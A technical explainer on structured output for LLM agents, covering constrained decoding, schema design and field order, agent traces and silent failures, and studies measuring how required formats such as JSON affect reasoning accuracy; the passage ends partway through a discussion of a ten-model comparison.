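# Structured output, reasoning quality and anomaly detection in LLM agents

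## What structured output and observability mean for an agent

An LLM agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text. The model can only write, so when a task requires querying a database or sending an email, the model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. The software developer Willison (2025) writes in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

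Companies that run agents use other programs to check much of the agents' work, since people cannot read every line. Structured output helps those programs because it must follow a stated machine-readable form, whereas free-form output only has to answer the task. Observability is the broader aim of being able to infer from a system's records what the system did and why. A language model's text is part of how the model arrives at an answer, and it is often the only account of how the model got there, so requiring structured output may affect both the reasoning and the account of it.

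### How a model writes and acts

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ₋₁, it computes a probability for every possible next token, p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The software around the model picks one token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) formally models the case where the most probable token is always picked, but deployed systems often draw one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, the model cannot change a token it has already written. It can only write a correction later, and everything it has written, including mistakes, remains input for the tokens that follow.

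An agent puts this process inside a second loop. A tool is a function that the surrounding software, the harness, can execute, such as a search, a calculation or a change to a file. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described the loop in a notation that still fits most agents. At step t the model has a context cₜ, which contains all earlier observations and actions plus the newest observation, and it chooses an action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | cₜ). The harness performs the action and returns the next observation. ReAct also allowed an action called a "thought", which is a piece of free text. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it is added to the context and can therefore influence later actions.

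The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or when the harness reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of iterations, which is a common safeguard according to Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*. A run is one attempt at one task, from request to final answer.

### One run in two forms

As a hypothetical example, an agent handles returns for a shop. A customer wants to send back order 4417, the shop accepts returns up to 30 days after delivery, and today is 4 April. The agent must accept or refuse the return, and its only tool looks up orders.

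In free-form output, the model might begin with "I need the delivery date before I can decide, so let's look up order 4417." The harness runs the lookup and adds the result, 3 March, to the context. The model then writes, "The parcel arrived 32 days ago, so I'm afraid this one falls just outside the return period."

The same run in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a widely used text format made of named fields and their values, could look like this:

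```json
{
  "reasoning": "The period starts at delivery. I need the date.",
  "action": {"tool": "look_up_order", "order_id": 4417},
  "answer": null
}
```

and, after the lookup:

```json
{
  "reasoning": "3 March to 4 April is 32 days. The limit is 30.",
  "action": null,
  "answer": "refuse"
}
```

The second version follows a schema, a description of which fields an output must have, in what sequence and of what type. This schema requires a text field called "reasoning", then an "action" that is either empty or names a tool and an order, given as a whole number, then an "answer" that is "accept", "refuse" or empty. A developer can describe the schema to the model, which doesn't guarantee that the output will follow it, or use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema.

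With the JSON version, a short program can check that the tool exists, that the order number matches the one in the customer's request, that the model has not filled in both an action and an answer, and that the decision is one of the two permitted words. The same program can check very little in the free-form version. It could search for the word "refuse", but the word never appears, and a sentence such as "I see no reason to refuse" would produce a false match. The harness even has to interpret the lookup request before acting on it, which is why tool requests are nearly always machine-readable, whatever the format of the rest of the output.

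JSON does not make everything checkable, though. The "reasoning" field is still prose, so a program can confirm that it is not empty but not that its argument is sound. If the developer added a field for the number of days since delivery, the program could redo the subtraction and compare the results. Dividing the output into more specific fields lets a program verify more of it, but also gives the model more to get right while it works on the task.

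Some of these demands are harder for a model to meet than a programmer may realize. Anthropic points out that software can convert code in a Markdown document to code inside JSON and back without loss, yet the JSON version is harder for a model to write because the model has to put escape characters before quotation marks and replace line breaks with codes. A diff, which lists the changes to a file, is harder still because its header gives the number of changed lines, and the model has to write the header before the lines.

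### Why the text before an answer matters

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a "chain of thought" as a series of intermediate reasoning steps, in ordinary language, that lead to a final output. In one example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A model that answered directly wrote 27. When its prompt included a worked solution to a similar problem, the model wrote out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

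Such steps can help partly because of the models' architecture. Most current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. The number of layers limits how many calculations can build on one another in one pass. Once the model has written an intermediate result, that result is part of the input for the next pass through all the layers, so further calculations can build on it.

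Li and colleagues turned this intuition into theorems. Without intermediate steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those solvable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose depth does not grow with the input length. With T intermediate steps and internal vectors whose size grows as the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, the transformer remains within AC⁰. The theorems concern what a transformer could compute with suitable internal settings, not what any trained model does compute. They explain why room for reasoning can matter, but they do not predict how much it matters for a given task.

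The position of the reasoning matters too. Wei and colleagues tried prompts in which the reasoning came after the answer, and these did about as well as prompts with no reasoning. The order of fields in a schema can therefore affect the quality of the answer, even though it normally makes no difference to a program that reads the JSON object. If the schema puts "answer" before "reasoning", a model that writes the object from left to right produces the answer before any reasoning that could inform it.

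Many recent models do part of this work in a separate phase called extended thinking, where they produce reasoning before the visible answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the technical documentation for this feature in the Claude models, describes the phase as a chance to try approaches, check intermediate results and drop the approaches that fail. The model returns this reasoning separately from the answer, so a schema for the answer doesn't have to apply to the reasoning.

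Anthropic never returns the raw text of a model's reasoning. Depending on a setting, the developer receives either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on many current Claude models. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the reasoning so that the model can continue from it, but the developer cannot read that copy. A separate reasoning phase may therefore leave the operator with less reasoning to inspect.

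### Traces and silent failures

The vocabulary for recording an agent's work comes from ordinary software engineering. *Observability primer*, from the open-source software monitoring project OpenTelemetry, describes observability as the ability to understand a system from the outside, by asking questions about it without knowing its inner workings. This requires the system to emit data about its own behaviour. The simplest kind is the log, a message with a time stamp, which need not belong to any particular request. A span is more informative because it records the name, start time, duration and other details of one unit of work. A trace joins the spans of a single request into one record, with a root span for the whole request and child spans for the operations inside it.

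For an agent, the trace is the ordered record of a run, and each span covers one model call, one tool call or the work of one sub-agent (a further agent to which the first hands part of the task). The trace of the returns run would be short:

| Span | Parent | Content | Duration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | none | customer's request in, "refuse" out | 2.9 s | OK |
| Model call 1 | Run | context in, lookup request out | 1.2 s | OK |
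| Tool call | Run | order 4417 in, 3 March out | 0.1 s | OK |
| Model call 2 | Run | longer context in, "refuse" out | 1.5 s | OK |

Real traces are much larger than this. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) puts a typical run at tens to a few hundred spans. Traces are useful because they record what the final response leaves out. *A²E* (2026) explains that durations help locate delays, statuses help locate failures, and separate spans make it possible to compare two runs and find where they diverge. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a five-agent system in which developers use traces to connect a wrong answer to the model call, tool call or routing decision that produced it.

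A run can go wrong even when the status column shows no errors. If the model had counted 29 days instead of 32 in the second model call and accepted the return, the lookup would still have worked, the JSON would still have satisfied the schema, and every status would still be OK. This is called a silent failure, which means that a run misses its goal without raising an error or crashing. Engineers commonly treat a conventional web service as healthy if it responds with HTTP 200, the standard code for success. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that for agents this code is no evidence of correctness. It adds that a fault can occur many steps before its symptom, as when an outdated memory record at step 3 leads to a failure at step 18.

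*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists several forms of silent failure. An agent may drift to tools or sub-agents irrelevant to the request, repeat the same calls in a cycle, or return an answer that lacks something the user asked for. It may also fail to notice that a tool returned a bad result, or fail to pass on context that the next agent needs. The paper counts any departure from intended behaviour, not only a missed goal, so it includes an agent that wastes money on repeated calls but still answers correctly.

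### The result, the actions and the stated reasons

A record of a run can show three things, which do not deserve equal trust. The result is what the agent delivered, here the word "refuse". The actions are what the agent did along the way, here the lookup of order 4417. The stated reasons are the model's own explanation, here the remark about 32 days.

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026), a logging framework for agents, divides records in a similar way. Its "operational" records cover calls inside the agent program, with their arguments, return values and timing. Its "contextual" records cover the program's interactions with outside systems such as databases and web services. Both kinds concern actions, while "cognitive" records hold prompts, model responses and any reasoning, plans or reflections the framework can extract from them.

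Knowing the result helps only if someone can judge it. The shop could recompute the number of days, but there may be no such test for a market analysis or a legal summary. Actions are easier to verify because the harness that performs a tool call can also record it, without relying on the model's own description. But the record covers only what the recording software can observe. According to *AgentSight* (2025), tools that trace an agent at the application level miss what happens in other processes on the machine, for instance when a command the agent started goes on to start others. Monitors at the operating system level detect those events but lack the context to distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one.

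Stated reasons are the easiest part of the record to read but the weakest as evidence. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour that suggests how it might have arrived at an answer, but they left open how to characterise the computation behind it. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) adds that a model can use the tokens before an answer purely as room for computation, in which case the words in them may describe reasoning unrelated to what the network computes. The line about 32 days makes a miscount easy to spot and shows that the model wrote "32 days" before it refused, but it does not prove that the count caused the refusal.

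### The two claims under test

The first claim is that a mandatory format harms reasoning. Developers who require agents to follow JSON schemas usually assume that the format will change how an answer looks but not how good it is. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this assumption an "implicit contract". Yao and colleagues had already remarked in 2022 that a fixed alternation of thoughts, actions and observations made reasoning less flexible, though that constrained the order of steps, not syntax. To test the claim, researchers give a model the same questions with and without a required format and compare its accuracy. If it answers 80% correctly in free form and 74% in JSON, the format has lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points.

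The second claim is that a mandatory format is needed to make anomalies visible, where an anomaly is any sign in the record that a run has gone wrong. AlSayyad and colleagues make a strong case for structured records that include the model's reasoning, but they describe a design and do not measure whether it catches more failures. The claim also needs to be divided, because in their design only the record of reasoning depends on the form of the output. The framework records actions by wrapping the agent's functions in its own code, which works whatever the model's prose looks like. To record reasoning, it looks for markers, tags or JSON fields that set the reasoning apart, and if it finds none, it passes the response through unchanged. A fair test of the second claim would therefore compare detectors on the same runs, giving some only what the surrounding software can record and others the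 model's structured account as well, and count the failures that only the second group finds.

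## How a format is imposed on a model

Developers can impose a format on a model in several ways, from asking for it in the prompt to using an interface that prevents the model from writing anything else. All of these methods control only the form of the output. A schema can ensure that the quantity in a food order is a whole number, but *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that it can't ensure that the agent turned down a dish that conflicts with the customer's allergy.

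### Requests, checks and retries

A developer can ask for a format by describing the fields in the prompt or pasting in the whole schema, perhaps with an example. The model then generates text as usual, so the format isn't guaranteed. The model may put a sentence before the JSON, leave out a field or use the wrong type of value. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers but receives the word "two".

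Training makes such errors rarer. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that an older GPT-4 model matched fewer than 40% of the complex schemas in the company's internal tests, while a newer GPT-4o model trained to follow complicated schemas reached 93% without any added constraint. Later models still produced malformed output. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from PDF documents, attributes 39% of the errors under prompting alone to stray commas and truncated JSON.

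A developer can add a program that checks each reply against the schema and repeats the request if the reply fails. Any reply that passes has the right form, but the program may reach its retry limit before one passes. If the prompt stays the same and a fraction v of replies is valid, the program needs 1/v attempts on average. Ray notes in *The Constraint Tax* (2026) that retries help with invalid JSON but not with a wrong answer in valid JSON, which the checker accepts.

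### JSON mode

JSON mode is a setting that makes the model output valid JSON but does not enforce a particular schema. The shop's returns agent could write `{"decision": "maybe"}`, which any JSON parser would accept, although the shop's program requires a field called "answer" containing one of two permitted words.

In JSON mode, the prompt still has to ask for JSON. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, warns that the model may otherwise write blank space until it reaches the token limit. OpenAI's API therefore rejects a JSON mode request if the string "JSON" is not in the context. Even with the instruction, an output that reaches the token limit can end halfway through an object.

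*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested models on 100 instructions, each paired with a schema and a correct output. Enforcing the general rules of JSON improved results for every model tested, and enforcing the specific schema improved them further.

### Constrained decoding, step by step

Constrained decoding takes a schema as well as a prompt, and the software that runs the model enforces the schema in four steps.

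The software begins by converting the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid strings. For a reduced version of the returns schema, without the "action" field, the rules could look like this:

```
output   ::= {"reasoning": string, "answer": decision}
decision ::= "accept" | "refuse" | null
```

*Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes how to convert larger schemas into grammar rules. The fixed fields of an object become a chain of rules, a choice between types becomes a set of alternatives, and a list of variable length becomes a rule that refers to itself. OpenAI uses context-free grammars, which can describe objects nested to any depth. A finite-state machine is simpler, but it can't count an unlimited number of open brackets because it has a fixed number of states.

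The grammar then determines which tokens the model may write next. A token is allowed if at least one valid output begins with the text so far plus that token. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) illustrates this with decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, every token except "A" is allowed. If the model writes ".2", only "42" and "1" remain, because a number can't contain a second decimal point. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, and testing each one at every step is slow. Willard and Louf's method lists the allowed tokens for every state of the machine in advance, so the software only has to look up the list for the current state. They released it in Outlines, an open-source library.

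Next, the software masks all other tokens, which means that it sets their probabilities to zero. Finally, it rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If m(v) is 1 for an allowed token v and 0 for any other, the new probability of a token is

p_mask(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · m(xₜ) / Σᵥ p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · m(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the returns agent has reached the "answer" field and the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.3, "refuse" 0.2 and "unclear" 0.5. The mask removes "unclear", and rescaling turns the other two values into 0.6 and 0.4. Within the "reasoning" field the same procedure restricts the model very little, since a JSON string can contain almost any text.

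The mask acts on the network's output and gives the network no information about the grammar, so a developer should describe the format in the prompt even when the software enforces it. Lee and colleagues excluded constrained decoding without any format guidance in the prompt from their experiments because it produced incoherent text. A mask can also cause a model to write a wrong value. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is about to write "89,000" in a field that permits only digits. The mask blocks the comma, which leaves the model in an unfamiliar position, and it may go on to write "890000".

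### What masking does to the model's preferences

Rescaling preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, but not those of complete outputs. The mask depends only on whether a token can lead to a valid output, not on how likely the model is to produce one from there.

Suppose the first token can be `a`, with probability 0.9, or `b`, with probability 0.1. Without a mask, the model's continuation has a 1% chance of being valid after `a` and a 100% chance after `b`. Both tokens can lead to a valid output, so the mask blocks neither, and the model still starts with `a` 90% of the time. If the model instead wrote freely and someone kept only the valid outputs, those starting with `a` would make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of all attempts, and those starting with `b` would make up 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. About 8% of the kept outputs (0.009/0.109) would then start with `a`.

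| First token | Model's probability | Valid continuations | Probability under masking | Share among the model's valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 1% | 90% | 8% |
| b | 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 92% |

Under masking, nine in ten outputs therefore start with "a". Later masks force the model into one of the few valid endings, to which it had assigned a very low probability.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, define the alternative. If P(w) is the model's probability for a complete output w, grammar-aligned decoding aims at the distribution

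Q(w) = P(w) · 1[w is valid] / Σ P(w′) · 1[w′ is valid]

where the bracket equals 1 for valid outputs and 0 for all others, and the sum runs over all outputs w′. To generate from Q one token at a time, the software would have to choose each token with a probability proportional to

p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · c(x₁, …, xₜ)

The factor c is the chance that the model, writing freely from that point, would end up with a valid output. In the example, c is 0.01 after a and 1 after b. Masking in effect replaces every c above zero with 1.

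Park and colleagues showed the distortion in Mixtral-8x7B. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without constraints. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that permitted only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, and only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model generated 0 as the first digit about half the time, after which 00000 was the only valid string.

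Exact grammar-aligned decoding is impractical because computing c requires considering every possible continuation. Retrying with an unchanged prompt samples from Q exactly, but it would take about nine attempts per valid output in the worked example, and far more with a restrictive grammar and a long output. Park and colleagues proposed an approximation called ASAp, which starts as ordinary masking. After each sample, it records how much probability the masks removed and lowers its estimates of c accordingly. In the example, a sample starting with a would lower the estimate for a, making b more likely in the next sample.

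ASAp improves only over repeated samples, so it offers no advantage to an agent that needs a single reply. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), ASAp is also slow when the model can produce very many invalid outputs, because it must encounter each one before it can exclude it. *TreeCoder* (Princis et al., 2025) describes two other approximations. One keeps a population of partial outputs and periodically resamples them, while the other repeatedly revises a complete output. Both converge on Q but require extra memory or computing time.

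This matters little if a good prompt already makes nearly all the model's outputs valid, because c is then close to 1 for every likely token, and masking and grammar-aligned decoding give nearly the same result.

### Forced function calls

To force a function call, the developer supplies a function name and a schema for its arguments, and sets the interface to require the model to answer by calling that function. The function does not have to do anything. Willison defined one for his data extraction software that he never intended to run, because the arguments gave him the data in the shape he wanted.

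The setting guarantees that the reply is a call, but not that its arguments match the schema. Guaranteeing a match also requires constrained decoding, which OpenAI and Anthropic apply when the developer adds `strict: true` to the function's definition. Without it, OpenAI's models produce function calls in JSON mode, so the arguments are valid JSON but may have the wrong fields.

A forced call is stricter than a schema for an ordinary reply because the model can't ask a question or say that the function doesn't fit. If a customer forgets to give an order number, a forced call to `look_up_order` with a required number must still include one, and the model may invent it. OpenAI warns that a model may also invent values under any schema when the input has little to do with it. It recommends using the prompt to tell the model what to return in that case, such as empty values, but these work only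 if the schema permits them.

### Why the order of fields matters

OpenAI's models write an object's fields in the order the schema lists them. A developer who lists the fields alphabetically would therefore put "answer" before "reasoning" and unintentionally make the model answer first.

Let q be the question, a the answer and r the reasoning. If the format puts the answer first, the model draws a from p(a | q) and then r from p(r | q, a). If the format puts the reasoning first, the model draws r from p(r | q) and then a from p(a | q, r). Only the second order lets the reasoning influence the answer.

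Constrained decoding makes putting the answer first more harmful, because a model that would have worked through the problem before answering can no longer do so in its visible output, though it may still have reasoned in a separate thinking phase. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found the same problem in prompts, where asking for the conclusion first removed the benefit of a structured reasoning method. An answer-first order also makes the trace misleading, because the "reasoning" field justifies a decision the model has already made, and a reader could mistake it for how the model reached that decision.

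A schema can leave room for reasoning by putting a field for it before the answer. OpenAI's example, a question about whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, puts a list of reasoning steps first. Geng and colleagues used the same order on three reasoning tasks with a small Llama model, and constrained decoding didn't lower accuracy on any of them.

### What the providers guarantee

OpenAI guarantees that the output matches the schema, with some exceptions. The model may refuse a request for safety reasons, in which case the refusal appears in a separate field, or it may reach the token limit before the object is complete. Output that matches the schema can still contain wrong values. The guarantee covers only part of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas. Every field must be required, for example, and no object may contain fields that the schema doesn't list. A developer can imitate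 an optional field by permitting `null`, as the returns schema does.

Anthropic offers two features, which developers can combine. It says that JSON outputs control its Claude models' responses and that strict tool use controls how the models call functions. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the second feature guarantees that the inputs to a tool match its schema by using grammar-constrained sampling, another term for constrained decoding. Both features entered public beta in November 2025 and became generally available in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025).

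Other companies that host models make similar distinctions. Groq's *Structured Outputs* offers a strict mode with constrained decoding, but its default is a "best-effort" mode without it. Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, checks a schema before using it and returns an error if it contains unsupported features. Amazon says that compiling a new grammar may take up to a few minutes, after which Bedrock stores the result for 24 hours.

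OpenAI's Ted Sanders gave such delays as one reason why strict mode was not the default for function calls at launch. In remarks Willison quoted, he added that failures under JSON mode and Structured Outputs are rarer but "more catastrophic", because a model that goes wrong can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

### How much of JSON Schema the engines support

A guarantee is useful only if the engine, the software that applies the constraint, supports the schema. To measure this support, Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from real software projects, including function definitions and system configurations. They counted how many schemas each engine accepted, then calculated its compliance rate, the share of accepted schemas for which it produced a valid output. This rate indicates how far a developer can rely on an engine once it has accepted a schema.

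The open-source engines ran with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, so their results aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's. The table gives results for the function definitions, most of which are simple, and for "GitHub Hard", a collection of schemas with 100 to 500 fields each.

| Engine | Function definitions: accepted | Function definitions: valid output | GitHub Hard: accepted | GitHub Hard: valid output |
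|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI rejected most of the difficult schemas but produced valid output for all those it accepted. Outlines accepted nearly half but produced valid output for only 3%, mainly because generation often exceeded the 40-second limit. Guidance had the highest compliance rate of the open-source engines in every collection. It was also faster than generation without constraints, because it can skip the model when the grammar allows only one continuation. But the benchmark's code is in the Guidance project's repository, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

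An engine can also accept a schema and enforce only part of it. Geng and colleagues tested for this with the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features. XGrammar failed to process schemas in 3 categories, but in 38 it allowed at least one output that the schema forbids. Guidance failed to process schemas in 25 categories and allowed forbidden outputs in one. A rejected schema is the lesser problem for an operator because it produces an error message. If an engine silently ignores a limit on a number, the operator may assume that the limit holds.

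These tests date from January 2025, before Anthropic offered the feature, and the products have changed since, but the gaps have not closed. *ExtractBench* found in February 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each supported only a subset of JSON Schema. *DConstrain* (2026) presents a new engine for diffusion language models (which don't have to write from left to right) and reports that the engine could not compile 18.6% of the schemas in its test. The most common causes were unsupported keywords or keyword combinations, while time and memory limits accounted for about a quarter of the failures.

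Operators still have reason to run an ordinary schema validator on the finished output, even when the engine is supposed to enforce the schema. The check needs no extra model call, and it catches truncated objects and violations of rules that the engine did not enforce.

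## How much accuracy a required format costs

Researchers measure the accuracy lost to a required format by subtracting accuracy under that format from free-form accuracy. The result depends on whether the two prompts are otherwise alike, how the researchers extract an answer from each reply, and whether constrained decoding enforces the format or the prompt only asks for it. Early experiments did not separate these factors, which explains much of the disagreement over their results.

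### The 2024 dispute

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five small or inexpensive models of the time on three reasoning tasks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. Last Letter asks for the last letter of each name in a list, joined into one string. Shuffled Objects describes a series of swaps between people and asks what one of them holds at the end. In four other tasks, the model had to choose a category, such as the most likely of 49 diseases for a patient.

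The models answered in free form and in a JSON, XML or YAML format described in the prompt, and some also answered in JSON mode. Each schema contained only a reasoning field and an answer field. The researchers averaged the results over nine prompts because small changes in wording can affect a model's score.

On GSM8K, some models lost a great deal of accuracy when the prompt asked for JSON, while Gemini 1.5 Flash lost almost none:

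| Model | Free-form accuracy | JSON accuracy | JSON replies that failed to parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Tam and colleagues concluded that parsing errors were not the main cause of the losses. This is convincing for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 27 points with almost no parsing errors, but less so for Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, where the percentage of replies that failed to parse is close to the number of points each lost. JSON scores improved when the researchers had Claude 3 Haiku repair the faulty replies. Much of the loss for these two models may therefore come from bad syntax rather than bad reasoning.

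GPT-3.5 Turbo did even worse in JSON mode on Last Letter, scoring 1.8%, compared with 56.7% in free form. This is probably because all of its JSON mode replies put the answer before the reasoning.

A format often helped on the tasks where the model had to choose a category. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right disease in 41.6% of cases when it answered in free form, 60.3% when the prompt asked for JSON and 84.9% in JSON mode. The researchers suggested that the format helped by narrowing the range of possible answers.

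Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that works on structured generation and so has a commercial interest in the outcome. Kurt's main objection was that the free-form and structured prompts differed in more than format. One JSON mode prompt told Llama 3 8B to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing the required fields.

Kurt also criticised the original paper's use of Claude 3 Haiku, which it called a "perfect text parser", to extract answers from the replies. For one set of free-form replies to Last Letter, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with Claude and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. The flexible patterns gave a higher figure because they also accepted answers with hyphens, spaces or quotation marks between the letters.

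Kurt then repeated the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B and better prompts. Structured output scored slightly higher on all of them: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter and 44% against 41% on Shuffled Objects. The largest gap, on Last Letter, amounts to six of 150 questions.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured Outputs Can Hurt the Performance of LLMs*, reran Kurt's code and found that the "unstructured" prompts for GSM8K and Last Letter also asked for JSON. For those tasks, Kurt had measured the effect of constrained decoding on a model already prompted to write JSON, so the comparison left out any accuracy lost by asking for JSON.

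Castillo rewrote the prompts so that the free-form version asked for ordinary text followed by an answer. Llama 3 8B still did about as well with structured output as with free-form output. Castillo then tested gpt-4o-mini, which Tam and colleagues had tested in an update to their paper. The table compares free-form accuracy with accuracy under an enforced JSON schema.

| Task | Tam and colleagues: free-form / schema | Castillo, no examples: free-form / schema | Castillo, three examples: free-form / schema |
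|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% / 91.7% | 94.3% / 93.5% | 93.9% / 93.0% |
| Last Letter | 83.1% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 87.3% | 92.0% / 93.3% |
| Shuffled Objects | 82.9% / 81.8% | 95.1% / 89.8% | 92.7% / 65.9% |

Kurt's objection to the prompts holds, especially for JSON mode. His objection to the answer extraction is weaker. The flexible patterns found more correct free-form answers than Claude did, so Claude had slightly understated free-form accuracy in that sample. The strict pattern would have rejected answers mostly because of their punctuation.

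Kurt's broader claim that structured output improves performance does not hold for every model. On Shuffled Objects, requiring the schema lowered gpt-4o-mini's score by 5 points when the prompt had no examples and by 27 points when it had three. Adding the examples lowered the free-form score by 2 points and the structured score by 24. Testing with a single prompt can therefore give a very misleading estimate of how much a required format reduces accuracy.

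### A causal test

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the instructions. They gave GPT-4o eight reasoning tasks and asked for answers in ordinary text, JSON, XML or YAML. They also varied the persona in the instructions, telling the model to solve the problem as a chef, detective, judge or artist instead of, say, a mathematics teacher. Every prompt asked for reasoning and then an answer.

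If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the causal effect of JSON is

E[Y | do(format = JSON)] − E[Y | do(format = text)]

where E is the average and "do" means that the researchers set the format themselves instead of observing which format someone happened to choose. They measured the effect of the persona in the same way. If both had an effect, a further test checked whether format and persona were statistically linked once correctness was taken into account.

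To decide whether a difference could be due to chance, they used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that a model answers correctly in one format and incorrectly in the other. Let b be the number it gets right only in free form and c the number it gets right only in JSON. If the format makes no difference, b and c should be similar. A common version of the test calculates

(b − c)² / (b + c)

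and treats a result above 3.84 as significant at the 0.05 level, which means that a difference at least this large would occur in about 5% of tests if the format had no effect.

Suppose a model answers 500 questions, with b = 40 and c = 20. Its accuracy falls by 4 percentage points, and the result is 400/60, or 6.7, which is significant. With 200 questions and the same proportions, b is 16 and c is 8. The loss is still 4 points, but the result is 64/24, or 2.7, which is not significant. A small test can therefore miss a loss that would matter to an operator.

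Yuan and colleagues report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of task and format, each counted once at the 0.05 significance level and once at the more lenient 0.1 level. Only two combinations showed an effect at 0.05. JSON lowered accuracy on Shuffled Objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, while YAML raised accuracy on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%. At 0.1, YAML also lowered accuracy on a task about whether code would compile, from 83.1% to 79.1%. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 24 tests at the 0.05 level, and two or three at 0.1.

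These results give little reason to expect a required format to greatly reduce GPT-4o's accuracy, but "no causal impact" is too strong. Several tasks had 200 questions or fewer, and one had 40. On that task, accuracy rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, but the difference was not significant. Pooling the results for different personas made the tests somewhat more sensitive but added no new questions.

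The results also did not fully carry over to GPT-4.1. Its accuracy on Shuffled Objects fell from 98.5% in free form to 85.9% in JSON, a highly significant loss. Yuan and colleagues report that the reasoning model o3 was consistently resilient.

*Capacity, Not Format*, a 2026 paper on structured reasoning, interprets the 43 scenarios as a sign that other factors may explain earlier reports that a required format lowers accuracy. That is a reasonable explanation of the 2024 JSON mode results, since the order of the fields changed along with the format. But GPT-4.1 lost 13 points in a comparison designed to exclude such factors. Castillo had found a loss for gpt-4o-mini on the same task, so GPT-4.1's loss is unlikely to be a quirk of one set of prompts.

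### Ten models and four formats

Lee and colleagues ran a larger comparison of free-form output with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a typesetting language), using ten models. Six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. The other four were closed models available through their providers' interfaces.

The researchers tested reasoning on three benchmarks. MATH-500 contains 500 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The third was a set of 500 ZebraLogic puzzles, in which the model must combine clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house. They tested open-ended writing on a fourth benchmark, WritingBench.

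All three structured prompts described the task. One added a grammar, one added two worked examples, and one added both. The researchers ran each prompt with and without constrained decoding. In the main comparison they switched off extended thinking, so any reasoning had to appear in the visible output.

The researchers gave credit for a correct answer even if the output broke the required format, so that syntax errors would not count as reasoning errors. For GPQA and ZebraLogic, software could find the chosen letter. MATH-500 was harder to score because a model can write the same answer in many ways, and the first scoring program rejected correct answers such as "10%" where the answer key had "10". The researchers replaced it with a language model that judged whether each answer was mathematically equivalent to the key. This reduced the average accuracy loss on MATH-500 from 10.1 to 6.6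 points, so about a third of the original loss had come from the scoring.

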